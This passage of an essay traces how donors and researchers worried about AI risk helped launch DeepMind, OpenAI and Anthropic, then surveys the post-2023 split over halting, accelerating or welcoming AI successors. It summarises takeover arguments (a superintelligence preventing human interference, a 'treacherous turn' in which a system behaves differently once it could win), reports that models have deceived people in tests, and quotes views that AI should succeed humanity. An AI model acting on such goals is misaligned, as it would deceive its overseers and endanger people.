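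The table combines tax filings, grant announcements and the donor list in MIRI's *Top Contributors*, along with an earlier version of that list from about 2022. "General support" means that the recipient could spend the money as it chose.

| Donor | Years | Amount | Recipient and stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Brian and Sabine Atkins** | From 2000 | Not on the public list | Singularity Institute, to create a Friendly AI |
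| **Peter Thiel** | From 2005 | $1.63 million | Singularity Institute; at first, to match other gifts |
| **Jeffrey Epstein's charity** | 2011 | $20,000 | World Transhumanist Association; no purpose reported |
| **Jaan Tallinn** | To about 2022 | $1.09 million | MIRI; no purpose listed |
| **Elon Musk** | 2015 | $10 million | Future of Life Institute, for research on beneficial AI |
| **Open Philanthropy** | 2016 | $500,000 | MIRI, general support |
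| **Open Philanthropy** | 2017 | $3.75 million | MIRI, general support |
| **Open Philanthropy** | 2019 | $2.1 million | MIRI, general support for two years |
| **Open Philanthropy** | 2020 | $7.7 million | MIRI, general support for two years |
| **Vitalik Buterin** | 2017–2021 | $5.41 million | MIRI; no purpose listed |
| **Vitalik Buterin** | 2021 | About $665 million in cryptocurrency | Future of Life Institute, mostly for its endowment and grants |
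| **Anonymous investor** | 2021 | $15.6 million in cryptocurrency | MIRI, spread over several years |
| **Survival and Flourishing Fund** | To July 2022 | Nearly $900,000 | MIRI; no purpose listed |
| **Alameda Research (FTX)** | By 2021 | $132,226 | MIRI; no purpose listed |

The figures are not fully comparable. MIRI counts matching money toward the total of the donor whose gift attracted it. It also names only donors who agree to appear, so its largest donor is missing from the list of contributors. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* describes that person only as an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021. Tallinn's total also understates his influence, because he supplies much of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes.

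MIRI has had more than 4,800 contributors, but a handful of them have provided most of its money. Thiel had apparently stopped giving by 2015, and he later turned against the people he had supported. Open Philanthropy and cryptocurrency investors replaced him as major donors. Buterin, who co-founded Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute over a hundred times as much as he gave MIRI, although that gift was in coins whose value depended on how many the institute could sell before the price fell. MIRI has continued to receive support, including $10 million from Moskovitz after its 2025 fundraiser (MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*).

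Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, supported effective altruism. In February 2022 he and his colleagues opened the FTX Future Fund, which committed more than $100 million within months to causes including AI safety and pandemic prevention. FTX collapsed that November, the fund's staff resigned, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. Many researchers lost grants they had been counting on, and some worried they would have to return money they had already spent.

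### The Singularity Summits

Donors met researchers at the Singularity Summits, conferences the Institute started with Kurzweil and Thiel. The Institute held seven between 2006 and 2012, in the Bay Area and New York. The first drew more than a thousand people to Stanford, and the San Francisco Chronicle called it a "coming-out party" for transhumanism. Admission was free until 2008, when the Institute began charging for tickets and accepting sponsors. The 2007 conference cost $101,577, and by 2010 the event was making a small profit.

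Kurzweil spoke at all seven Singularity Summits, Thiel at four and Tallinn at two. The speakers also included critics. Douglas Hofstadter and the environmentalist Bill McKibben spoke at the first summit, and John Horgan spoke in 2008, the year he called the Singularity a religious vision. The organisers also attracted people who were already prominent in their fields, such as Google's research director Peter Norvig, Intel's chief technology officer Justin Rattner and the Nobel Prize-winning psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

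A ticket holder could therefore hear a serious neuroscientist, a campaigner against ageing and a billionaire on the same weekend. The mixture probably made unusual ideas look more respectable, and it gave people with projects a chance to meet people with money. *SIAI—An Examination* reports that the recordings drew hundreds of thousands of online viewers, but notes that the benefits of a conference are hard to measure because most come later. The speakers in 2012, for example, included Chris Olah, a young programmer with a fellowship from Thiel's foundation, who co-founded Anthropic nine years later.

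In December 2012, just as the Summit was becoming successful, the Institute sold it to Singularity University, along with the name "Singularity Institute" and its web address. On 30 January 2013 the Institute announced its new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The Institute had good reasons for the change. People confused it with Singularity University, and many associated the word "Singularity" with Kurzweil's forecasts, whereas the Institute now wanted to do mathematics. Narrowing its programme also addressed some of Karnofsky's criticism that its staff were doing too many other things. But the Institute lost its best way of meeting outsiders. Singularity University used the Summit name mainly for business events, and nothing quite replaced the old mixture.

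### DeepMind's first investor

The journalist Keach Hagey, who wrote a biography of the OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman, traces much of the AI industry to a meeting at the 2010 Summit. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey writes that Yudkowsky influenced Thiel's early investments in AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped the company reach Thiel.

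The founder he inspired was Shane Legg, Goertzel's former employee. After his doctorate, Legg went to University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had returned to university to study the brain. In a 2009 lecture, Legg predicted superintelligence by about 2030 and warned that people might not be able to control it. When someone in the audience asked how to stop it, he laughed and repeated the question. In *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (Ferriss, 2026), Mallaby, who wrote the DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*, says this lecture led to DeepMind's founding.

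That probably gives the lecture too much credit, because Hassabis already had the ambition to build AI. Hodson reports in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis was talking in 1997 about building a program to beat the best human players at Go, and that he chose neuroscience as preparation for work on AI. Legg brought him a theory of machine intelligence and a circle of people who took AGI seriously.

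The two men needed an investor willing to back a company with no product. The closest Hassabis had come to finding one was David Gammon, an eccentric financier who saw a religious side to AGI and described it as finding "God's algorithm". Hassabis spent a year trying to get an invitation to the Summit, where he mainly wanted a minute with Thiel. In August 2010 he gave a talk there on what AI could learn from neuroscience, with the name DeepMind on his opening slide.

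Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Thiel, according to *Book Review*, an account of Mallaby's history in the newsletter Millicosm. Hassabis knew that Thiel had been a strong chess player. Hassabis later recalled catching Thiel's attention by saying that chess works so well because the knight and the bishop have the same value but completely different powers. Thiel invited the founders to come back and explain their company.

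Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, pressed for the investment in DeepMind when most people considered AI a dead end (Shortform, 2026). The company raised £2 million, and Hodson attributes £1.4 million of this to Thiel. Tallinn also invested.

Thiel's reasons were different from Yudkowsky's. At the 2009 Summit he had said that his greatest fear was a Singularity that took too long, rather than a robot uprising, because the economy needed new technology to grow. He was funding both a nonprofit that warned about superintelligence and a company that hoped to build something like it, which was consistent enough if he mainly wanted progress. Legg thought AI was the greatest risk of the century, but he still thought it better to build than to wait, as he had argued with Yudkowsky in 2008.

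### The sale to Google

DeepMind soon needed more money than its first investors would provide. In 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an important image-recognition contest, and large companies began competing for people who could build them. *Book review*, a LessWrong discussion of Mallaby's history, reports that by late 2012 Thiel had declined to invest further because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer found the second reason bizarre, since hardly anybody in 2012 thought AGI was mainstream.

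Musk had bought a small stake in DeepMind and boasted about it to Larry Page, one of Google's founders. Google, Facebook and Musk all tried to buy the company. Facebook offered the most, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google could promise enough computing power, and in January 2014 it bought DeepMind for $600 million, according to Hodson. Other reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million.

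Hodson gives the early investors' return as 5,000%. If so, the £1.4 million became about £70 million, roughly seventy times everything the Thiel Foundation gave the Singularity Institute, though some of the profit belonged to other investors in Thiel's fund. Unlike MIRI's donors, who could hope only for a safer world, DeepMind's investors could expect to get rich if the technology worked, even if nobody had learned to control it.

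To keep some control for themselves, DeepMind's founders signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement with Google that put any AGI DeepMind created under an ethics board. One of Hodson's anonymous sources said in 2019 that this gave DeepMind solid legal protection. But the Millicosm *Book Review* calls the plan a complete failure, since the oversight committee no longer exists and Google has fully absorbed the company.

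### OpenAI

The committee did lead to the founding of a rival to DeepMind. Musk and the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended its 2015 meeting at the offices of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and both soon helped to start the rival. Mallaby writes that Hassabis thought they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then double-crossed him.

Musk had his own reasons to distrust Google. He had lost the bidding for DeepMind, and at a party he and Page had argued about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. Page accused him of being "speciesist", meaning prejudiced in favour of his own species. Musk had also read Bostrom. In August 2014 he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

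Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, came to the project in a similar way. In February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and he recommended Bostrom's book. He thanked several people for reading drafts, including Karnofsky, Luke Muehlhauser and Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who later co-founded Anthropic. Hagey adds that conversations between Thiel and Altman about DeepMind's progress contributed to the idea of OpenAI.

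In a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public through a later lawsuit, Altman said that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". His reason for entering the race was much the same argument that Vinge had used in 1993 to explain why a race was unavoidable.

OpenAI announced its founding as a nonprofit in December 2015, with pledges of $1 billion from Musk, Altman, Thiel, Hoffman and others. It received much less, and later said that Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million.

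In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, about twice what it gave MIRI in all the years to 2022. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, because the foundation wanted to influence how the company handled safety. Open Philanthropy's frank disclosure of its ties to OpenAI showed how few people were making these large decisions. Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, also advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

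### Anthropic and the people in between

In late 2020 Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety and direction. They founded Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first investment round, which raised $124 million, and Moskovitz also took part. In 2022 FTX supplied $500 million of a $580 million round. This investment, rather than any donation, was Bankman-Fried's largest contribution to the field. The sale of the shares eventually raised more than $1 billion for FTX's creditors.

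The evidence that founders and early staff came from these communities varies a good deal in strength:

| Person | Company | Connection | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shane Legg** | DeepMind co-founder | Worked with Goertzel; argued with Yudkowsky about safety | His own comments online |
| **Demis Hassabis** | DeepMind co-founder | Spoke at the 2010 Summit but never joined the movement | Summit programme; Mallaby |
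| **Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár** | DeepMind researchers | Gave MIRI about $33,000 and $47,000 | MIRI's list of donors |
| **Elon Musk** | OpenAI co-founder | Recommended *Superintelligence* | His 2014 post |
| **Sam Altman** | OpenAI co-founder | Recommended *Superintelligence*; credits Yudkowsky's influence | His 2015 essay and a 2023 post |
| **Paul Christiano** | Early OpenAI researcher | Took part in MIRI's workshops | MIRI's conversation with Karnofsky |
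| **Dario Amodei** | OpenAI, then Anthropic co-founder | Advised Open Philanthropy | The foundation's disclosure |
| **Chris Olah** | OpenAI, then Anthropic co-founder | Spoke at the 2012 Summit | Summit programme |

Giving tens of thousands of dollars to MIRI shows more commitment than recommending a bestseller, which means only that someone read it and liked it. Other founders had different backgrounds. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, had helped build the Toronto network, and Jared Kaplan of Anthropic was a theoretical physicist. Daniela Amodei, also of Anthropic, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term "effective altruism".

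### Did people who feared AGI start the race to build it?

Altman made the strongest version of this claim in 2023, when he wrote that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, because he "got many of us interested in AGI", helped DeepMind find funding and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was partly teasing a man who wanted to shut his company down. But he was in a position to know about OpenAI, and Hagey's account matches his on DeepMind.

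Each company also helped cause the next. Musk and Altman started OpenAI because they did not trust Google with AGI, and the Amodeis started Anthropic because they lost confidence in OpenAI. Hassabis had hoped that the best researchers would work together on one careful project, like the Manhattan Project. His rivals shared his fear of a badly managed AGI, but it gave them a reason to compete with him.

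Some safety research was also useful for building products. In 2017 Christiano, Legg, Amodei and three colleagues published a method for training AI from human preferences. A person watches two short clips of a program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second program learns to predict these choices and uses its predictions to score the first program, which is trained to raise its score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula, from about 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

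The researchers wanted a way to give machines goals that people could recognise but not define, which was close to Yudkowsky's old problem. OpenAI later used the same approach to train language models to follow instructions. This made the models much easier to sell and helped turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT.

The first evidence against the claim is the Toronto network, AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained on two graphics cards made for video games. In the 2012 contest, which gave programs five guesses at what was in each photograph, AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the pictures and the next best entry on 26.2%. Its designers owed nothing important to the Singularity Institute. They had cheaper chips, a large collection of labelled pictures and a method that Hinton's field had been improving since the 1980s.

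Large companies recognised the importance of deep learning without Yudkowsky's help. Google had started its own deep-learning group in 2011 with the help of Andrew Ng, who thought fears of superintelligence were silly. Facebook opened a laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, another sceptic. Google researchers also invented the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic depend. If Thiel had never met Hassabis, Google and Facebook would still have had the chips, the data and most of the researchers.

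Even as chips got cheaper, somebody had to decide to spend a great deal of money on them. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, a company that spends 100 times as much as its rivals on training a model gets computing power that they would have to wait about thirteen years for at their current spending. OpenAI made that kind of bet on language models when many academics thought the approach crude, and several of the people who made the bet later founded Anthropic. They were willing to bet so much partly because they already believed that AGI was possible and might come soon.

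Their rivals could have made the same bet later, once smaller models had begun to earn money. Google had capable language models before ChatGPT but was slow to release them. According to the LessWrong *Book review*, OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out in November 2022 after a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release something similar. People worried about AGI had founded both companies, but at least at that moment, each was pushing the other to go faster. Mallaby thinks companies had little incentive to be cautious once consumers had embraced ChatGPT.

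These communities therefore probably brought the race forward by several years, though no one can measure how many. DeepMind might have found another backer, and deep learning would have made someone rich without these communities. But companies openly aiming at AGI seem less likely to have appeared as early as 2010 and 2015, or to have recruited so many talented people, without a community that had taken the idea seriously for a decade. MIRI, which began with the aim of speeding up AI, now says that its efforts to prevent the present danger failed.

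The founders would answer that a race was coming anyway and that they improved it by taking part. Mallaby leans towards thinking the race was inevitable. The LessWrong reviewer was not convinced, pointing out that hostile governments had agreed on treaties to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, and that Musk and Altman seemed to have reasons for competing that had nothing to do with China. By 2015 hardly anyone had tried to negotiate limits on AGI, so Altman had little evidence for his near certainty that nobody could stop its development. Stopping it became much harder once he and others had acted on that belief.

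## Halt, accelerate or be replaced: the split since 2023

Serious public efforts to stop AGI began only in 2023, eight years after Altman had told Musk that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. ChatGPT had by then brought the subject to the attention of governments. People who had once shared mailing lists, conferences and donors gave those governments contradictory advice:

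| Person | Earlier role | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| **Eliezer Yudkowsky** | Founded the Singularity Institute to build superintelligence quickly | Wants a worldwide halt |
| **Max More** | Co-founded the Extropians | Opposes a pause, because delay costs lives |
| **Peter Thiel** | Gave the Singularity Institute $1.63 million | Fears a world government that stops technology at least as much as AI |
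| **Jaan Tallinn** | Gave to MIRI; invested in DeepMind and Anthropic | Says AI terrifies him, and has kept his stake in Anthropic |
| **Elon Musk** | Paid for safety research; co-founded OpenAI | Builds AI, and expects people to lose control of it |
| **Dario Amodei** | Advised Open Philanthropy | Runs Anthropic, and wants the industry to slow down |

### From a six-month pause to a shutdown

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed it, including Musk, who had incorporated his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks earlier. No major laboratory paused. In May the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global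 priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no remedy, so they could sign it and carry on working.

Yudkowsky did not sign the March letter, which he thought asked for too little. In *TIME* he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs and said states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week, according to MIRI, and many readers who knew nothing about the field took it more calmly than he had expected.

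In January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI's leaders had become less hopeful about solving alignment in time because the research programme they started in 2017 had "largely failed". Governments seemed more promising to them than before, because ChatGPT had made politicians and the public more willing to listen. Bourgon still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but he knew of no plan with better odds.

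MIRI wanted the major powers to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) specified a halt lasting "a very long time". If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI thought they could at least build an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project later. In a paper on communications, MIRI gave its objective as "Shut it Down" and ruled out the usual political method of asking for a little and compromising.

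Lisa Thiergart, who worked at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI was best at research, and that regulators and company leaders needed technical evidence and safety standards more than philosophical arguments. A reader on LessWrong objected that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them starting from similar assumptions, so their failure was weak evidence about whether the problem could be solved. That seems right, but MIRI's case depended on time as well as difficulty. In a poll of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was nine years until AGI, and on that estimate a solution that took twenty years would come too late.

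### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published the fullest popular version of their case in September 2025. The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers grow an AI system rather than design it. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system scores well, and nobody can read off what goals those numbers contain.
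2. A system trained in this way will probably end up wanting something other than what its developers intended. Natural selection "trained" people to have children and eat energy-rich food, and they invented contraceptives and calorie-free sweeteners.
3. A superintelligence with unintended goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need, and a reason to prevent people from interfering.
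4. It would win any conflict, probably by means that people had not thought of.
5. Developers therefore have to get the goals right on the first attempt, and with present methods they will not.

Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and would also ban research into more efficient training methods. They need the second ban because a limit on chips alone would become less effective as training methods improved. If the computing power needed to train a given AI halved each year, the limit would have to be about a thousand times lower after ten years to have the same effect.

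The book became a *New York Times* bestseller, with endorsements from well outside the field, including one from the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke. Some of the most detailed criticism came from people close to the authors' community. William MacAskill, a philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism, thought the book's comparison with evolution was weak because developers can look inside an AI model and test it in situations it has not yet met, while natural selection could do neither with people. Clara Collier, the editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, complained that the book barely defended the idea of a sudden jump in ability, although much of its argument seems to depend on one.

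If AI improves gradually, developers can study each system before building a slightly stronger one, and the fifth step looks less secure. The authors answer that a system too weak to overpower people may behave differently from one that could, because its situation is different. Bostrom had made nearly the same point with his "treacherous turn". This is a good reason to distrust reassuring tests, but it doesn't support the near certainty of the book's title. A reader could find the first three steps plausible and put the chance of extinction at 10%, which would still justify drastic measures.

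In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a second major appeal. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for it. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist. Hardly any of the celebrities and politicians who signed had a connection with the old mailing lists.

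### A ban in Congress

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar turned the idea into a bill. As summarised by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would do the following:

- ban any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules and a process for reviewing models
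- punish violators with up to 20 years in prison, or with the "corporate death penalty" if they are companies
- commit the United States to seeking similar bans abroad

The first definition is much wider than Bostrom's. It covers systems that only *match* people across a broad range of tasks, which most researchers call AGI, and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also prohibit systems with "precursor" characteristics, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests. The magazine *Reason* argued that the bill would criminalise AI that people use today, which may be true on a literal reading.

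*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes supporters who work at the companies the bill would restrain. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and said that people "shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of current AI development. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying he preferred "a more measured approach".

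Opponents of the domestic pause mostly say that China would carry on while America stopped. Sanders answered that Ronald Reagan, a fierce anti-communist, had negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That example supports an agreement with China better than a domestic pause, because Reagan gave up American missiles only after the Soviet Union agreed to give up its own. Casar acknowledged the industry's objection about China but replied that no other industry gets to set its own limits based on how much risk it can tolerate.

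The bill has not become law. It had little chance in a Republican Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but the bill would still need Trump's signature.

Many rationalists who want AI development to slow down would not want the bill's ban to be permanent. Bourgon wrote in 2024 that MIRI would consider it an enormous tragedy if people never developed superintelligence, and described Soares's suggestion that researchers first try to copy or enhance human minds. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote in an open letter of October 2026 that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn people to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). Alexander and Bourgon want a delay so that the Extropians' hopes can come true safely, but many of the voters they need as allies share none of those hopes.

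### The case for speed

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began among anonymous Twitter accounts in 2022. Its name mocked effective altruism. Its best-known founder was Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked at Google and posted as "Beff Jezos". The investor Marc Andreessen put Verdon's account on a list of "patron saints" in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. Andreessen seems to have been a powerful admirer rather than a founder, although Mathur (2026) says in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, that he launched the movement with Verdon.

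Verdon and his co-founders appealed to thermodynamics. Some physicists think that matter tends to organise itself into forms that capture energy and dissipate it as heat, and that life is one example. Civilisations do this on a larger scale, and more intelligent ones could do it on an even larger scale, so the founders urged people to go along with the tendency. This is a weak argument about what people should do, because a process that dissipates energy quickly can still be harmful, as a forest fire is.

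The accelerationists' political argument was better. Any authority strong enough to stop AI research everywhere would itself be dangerous, and strict licensing tends to protect the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers. Vitalik Buterin, who had given large sums to both MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, accepted much of this in 2023 but proposed speeding up selectively, favouring technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as vaccines and secure software.

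Andreessen based his case on the lives he said would be lost if AI were slowed. He wrote that letting people die when AI could have saved them was a form of murder. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) notes that he listed "existential risk" and the precautionary principle among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. Max More argued more calmly against the proposed 2023 pause, in the spirit of his proactionary principle, pointing out that people are already dying of ageing and disease. In the 1990s, Yudkowsky had also cited the number of people dying each day as a reason to hurry.

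A count of the lives at stake does not clearly favour faster AI development. Bostrom's comparison of AI with surgery suggests that a short delay could be worthwhile even if AI would let people live for centuries, and that waiting would do less harm if AI would save fewer lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI will eventually prevent one death in 20, a year's delay would mean about 3 million deaths that it would have prevented. Cutting the risk of extinction by 0.04 of a percentage point would save more lives than that, counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive.

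Accelerationists can reply that the delay might not reduce the risk. A year's delay is useful only if researchers learn something during it and careless laboratories don't catch up while careful ones wait. Some would add that AI offers protection against other dangers, such as a pandemic. These are reasonable doubts about whether a particular pause would work, but they do not justify Andreessen's view that caution is a kind of murder.

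### Those who would welcome a successor

Andreessen insisted that machines work for people. Others expect machines to take over, and some approve. In *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel, who defines AI successionists as people who think that AI "is our rightful heir" and that it is wrong to hold the machines back, even if humanity goes extinct. Moravec had said much the same in the 1990s.

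The most distinguished advocate today is Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward. In 2023 he urged people to "prepare for, but not fear, the inevitable succession from humanity to AI". He later gave his reasoning in four steps:

1. No government or consensus speaks for all of humanity.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates.
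3. They will not stop at human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings tend to gain resources and power.

He concluded that people could choose how to feel about their successors, and might well be proud of them, as parents are of their children. Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who organises meetings on the subject, wants people to build only a "worthy successor", one so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it decide the future.

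Sutton's first step describes present conditions, which could change. Governments that agree about little else have restricted nuclear weapons and phased out chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Even if succession were inevitable, that would not make it good. The moral argument is harder to dismiss. If a machine could have a richer life than any person, preferring people because they are human looks like the prejudice that Larry Page accused Musk of. But nobody knows whether any machine has experiences. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned of a future full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, which he compared to a Disneyland without children. Most of the people whom machines would replace have also not agreed to it.

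Verdon's group stood close to this position. In their 2022 statement of principles, they said they had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" of intelligence and life, and contrasted themselves with transhumanists on this point. Torres, who opposes both camps, describes the same difference as a quarrel between those who want new machines to displace people and those who want to become posthuman themselves. But Torres calls both sides "pro-extinctionist", arguing that posthumans would have no reason to keep ordinary people around. Many transhumanists neither share this prediction nor want it to come true. Torres cites Amodei as an example but concedes that he would probably never say publicly that humanity should die out.

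### What did Musk mean?

In 2014 Musk wrote, as quoted by Quotewise, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was increasingly probable. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's operating system and then hands over to it. According to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, if Musk was right, humans exist to bring about a superintelligence, and their last job is to sit back and watch.

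On 5 October 2026 Musk again compared humanity to a bootloader, with apparent approval, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars "is a great success condition for a biological bootloader". The psychologist Geoffrey Miller said that Musk's endgame was finally clear, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines. Dean Ball of OpenAI asked Andreessen and another accelerationist whether they agreed with Musk that people were building a successor species. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted the remark more mildly, saying Musk had recast his old warning but was still concerned about the risks.

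Trump had ordered that artificial intelligence be renamed "Super Intelligence". Pearl (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on ‘Super Intelligence’* that Musk adopted the term the day before and promised to rename one of his companies. When a user remarked that Musk had been calling it that since 2014, Musk replied with the sentence about the bootloader. He may have been joking about his own old post.

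A longer interview with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October, is better evidence of Musk's views. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), he said people could not stay in control of machines that think and improve much faster than they do. He expected superintelligence to treat people as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without actively ruling them. To make this more likely, he wanted developers to give AI a love of truth and a strong curiosity, so that it would find human civilisation worth preserving. In an older remark collected by organism.earth, he called merging with AI the best case.

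Musk probably expects people to survive but lose power, which is not the same as wanting them gone. It is still an alarming forecast from someone building the machines. Chimpanzees are endangered, and their reserves last only as long as people choose to protect them. Curiosity is also a weak safeguard, since scientists who were very curious about chimpanzees used to infect them with diseases.

### Thiel changes sides

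Thiel's move from donor to opponent looks less abrupt in his own account, in which it was the institute's people who changed. In 2009 he told the Singularity Summit that his greatest fear was that the Singularity would take too long. He later recalled meeting some of the institute's people again around 2015 and finding that they had lost their enthusiasm and gone from transhumanists to Luddites in fifteen years.

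In a February 2024 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen (*Political Theology*, Conversations with Tyler), Thiel compared effective altruists and the San Francisco Bay Area's rationalists to Calvinists. He said they claimed publicly to be rational but privately believed that a human mind was "all just spaghetti code" and could never be right about anything. He agreed that fears about AI deserved to be taken seriously, but he wanted to add "a one-world totalitarian government" to the list of existential risks and found it at least as scary as the others. In Christian terms, he said, people worry about Armageddon but perhaps should worry more about the Antichrist, who comes first.

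He developed the idea in four private lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025. In recordings obtained by *The Washington Post*, he described the Antichrist of this century as "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", naming as examples the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky, whose salary he had once helped to pay. His underlying argument is that frightened people will accept a great deal of control in exchange for safety, and that a world government would leave them nowhere to escape to.

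That is a serious objection to the enforcement Yudkowsky wants. But states have inspected one another's nuclear plants for decades without forming a world government, and the factories that make the most advanced chips are few and easy to find. Thiel has more confidence in some kinds of state power than his lectures suggest, since he co-founded Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and intelligence agencies. When the columnist Ross Douthat asked him in June 2025 whether he would prefer the human race to endure, he hesitated for some time before saying yes. He then spoke of people transforming their hearts, minds and bodies, much as a transhumanist might.

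### Building it while warning about it

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei called for AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk quickly agreed (The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*). *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) summarises Amodei's plan in three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside the leading laboratories with the same access as employees, companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and a global agreement that included China would eventually follow.

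People who build AI they fear usually argue that someone will build it anyway, so it should be someone careful. Their warnings may also carry more weight, because they know the technology and could lose money if it were restricted. Tallinn, who could make a fortune when Anthropic goes public, said at the United Nations in September that he was completely terrified. According to Mathur, he defends his stake by saying he invests because he fears AI will kill everyone, not to make a profit.

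In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the dangers worse. But he pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell its shares, and he asked why the industry should police itself at all. Sanders went further, saying that if the leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them make their products more advanced.

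The companies' next actions partly answer the charge of hypocrisy. In October Anthropic gave six people from the evaluator METR access similar to that of employees, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. These steps were concrete, but they were also the easiest to take, because an evaluator can tell the public how fast a company is moving without slowing it down. To slow down, each company would have to trust its rivals to do the same, and Amodei had written that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

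### Who is heard in late 2026

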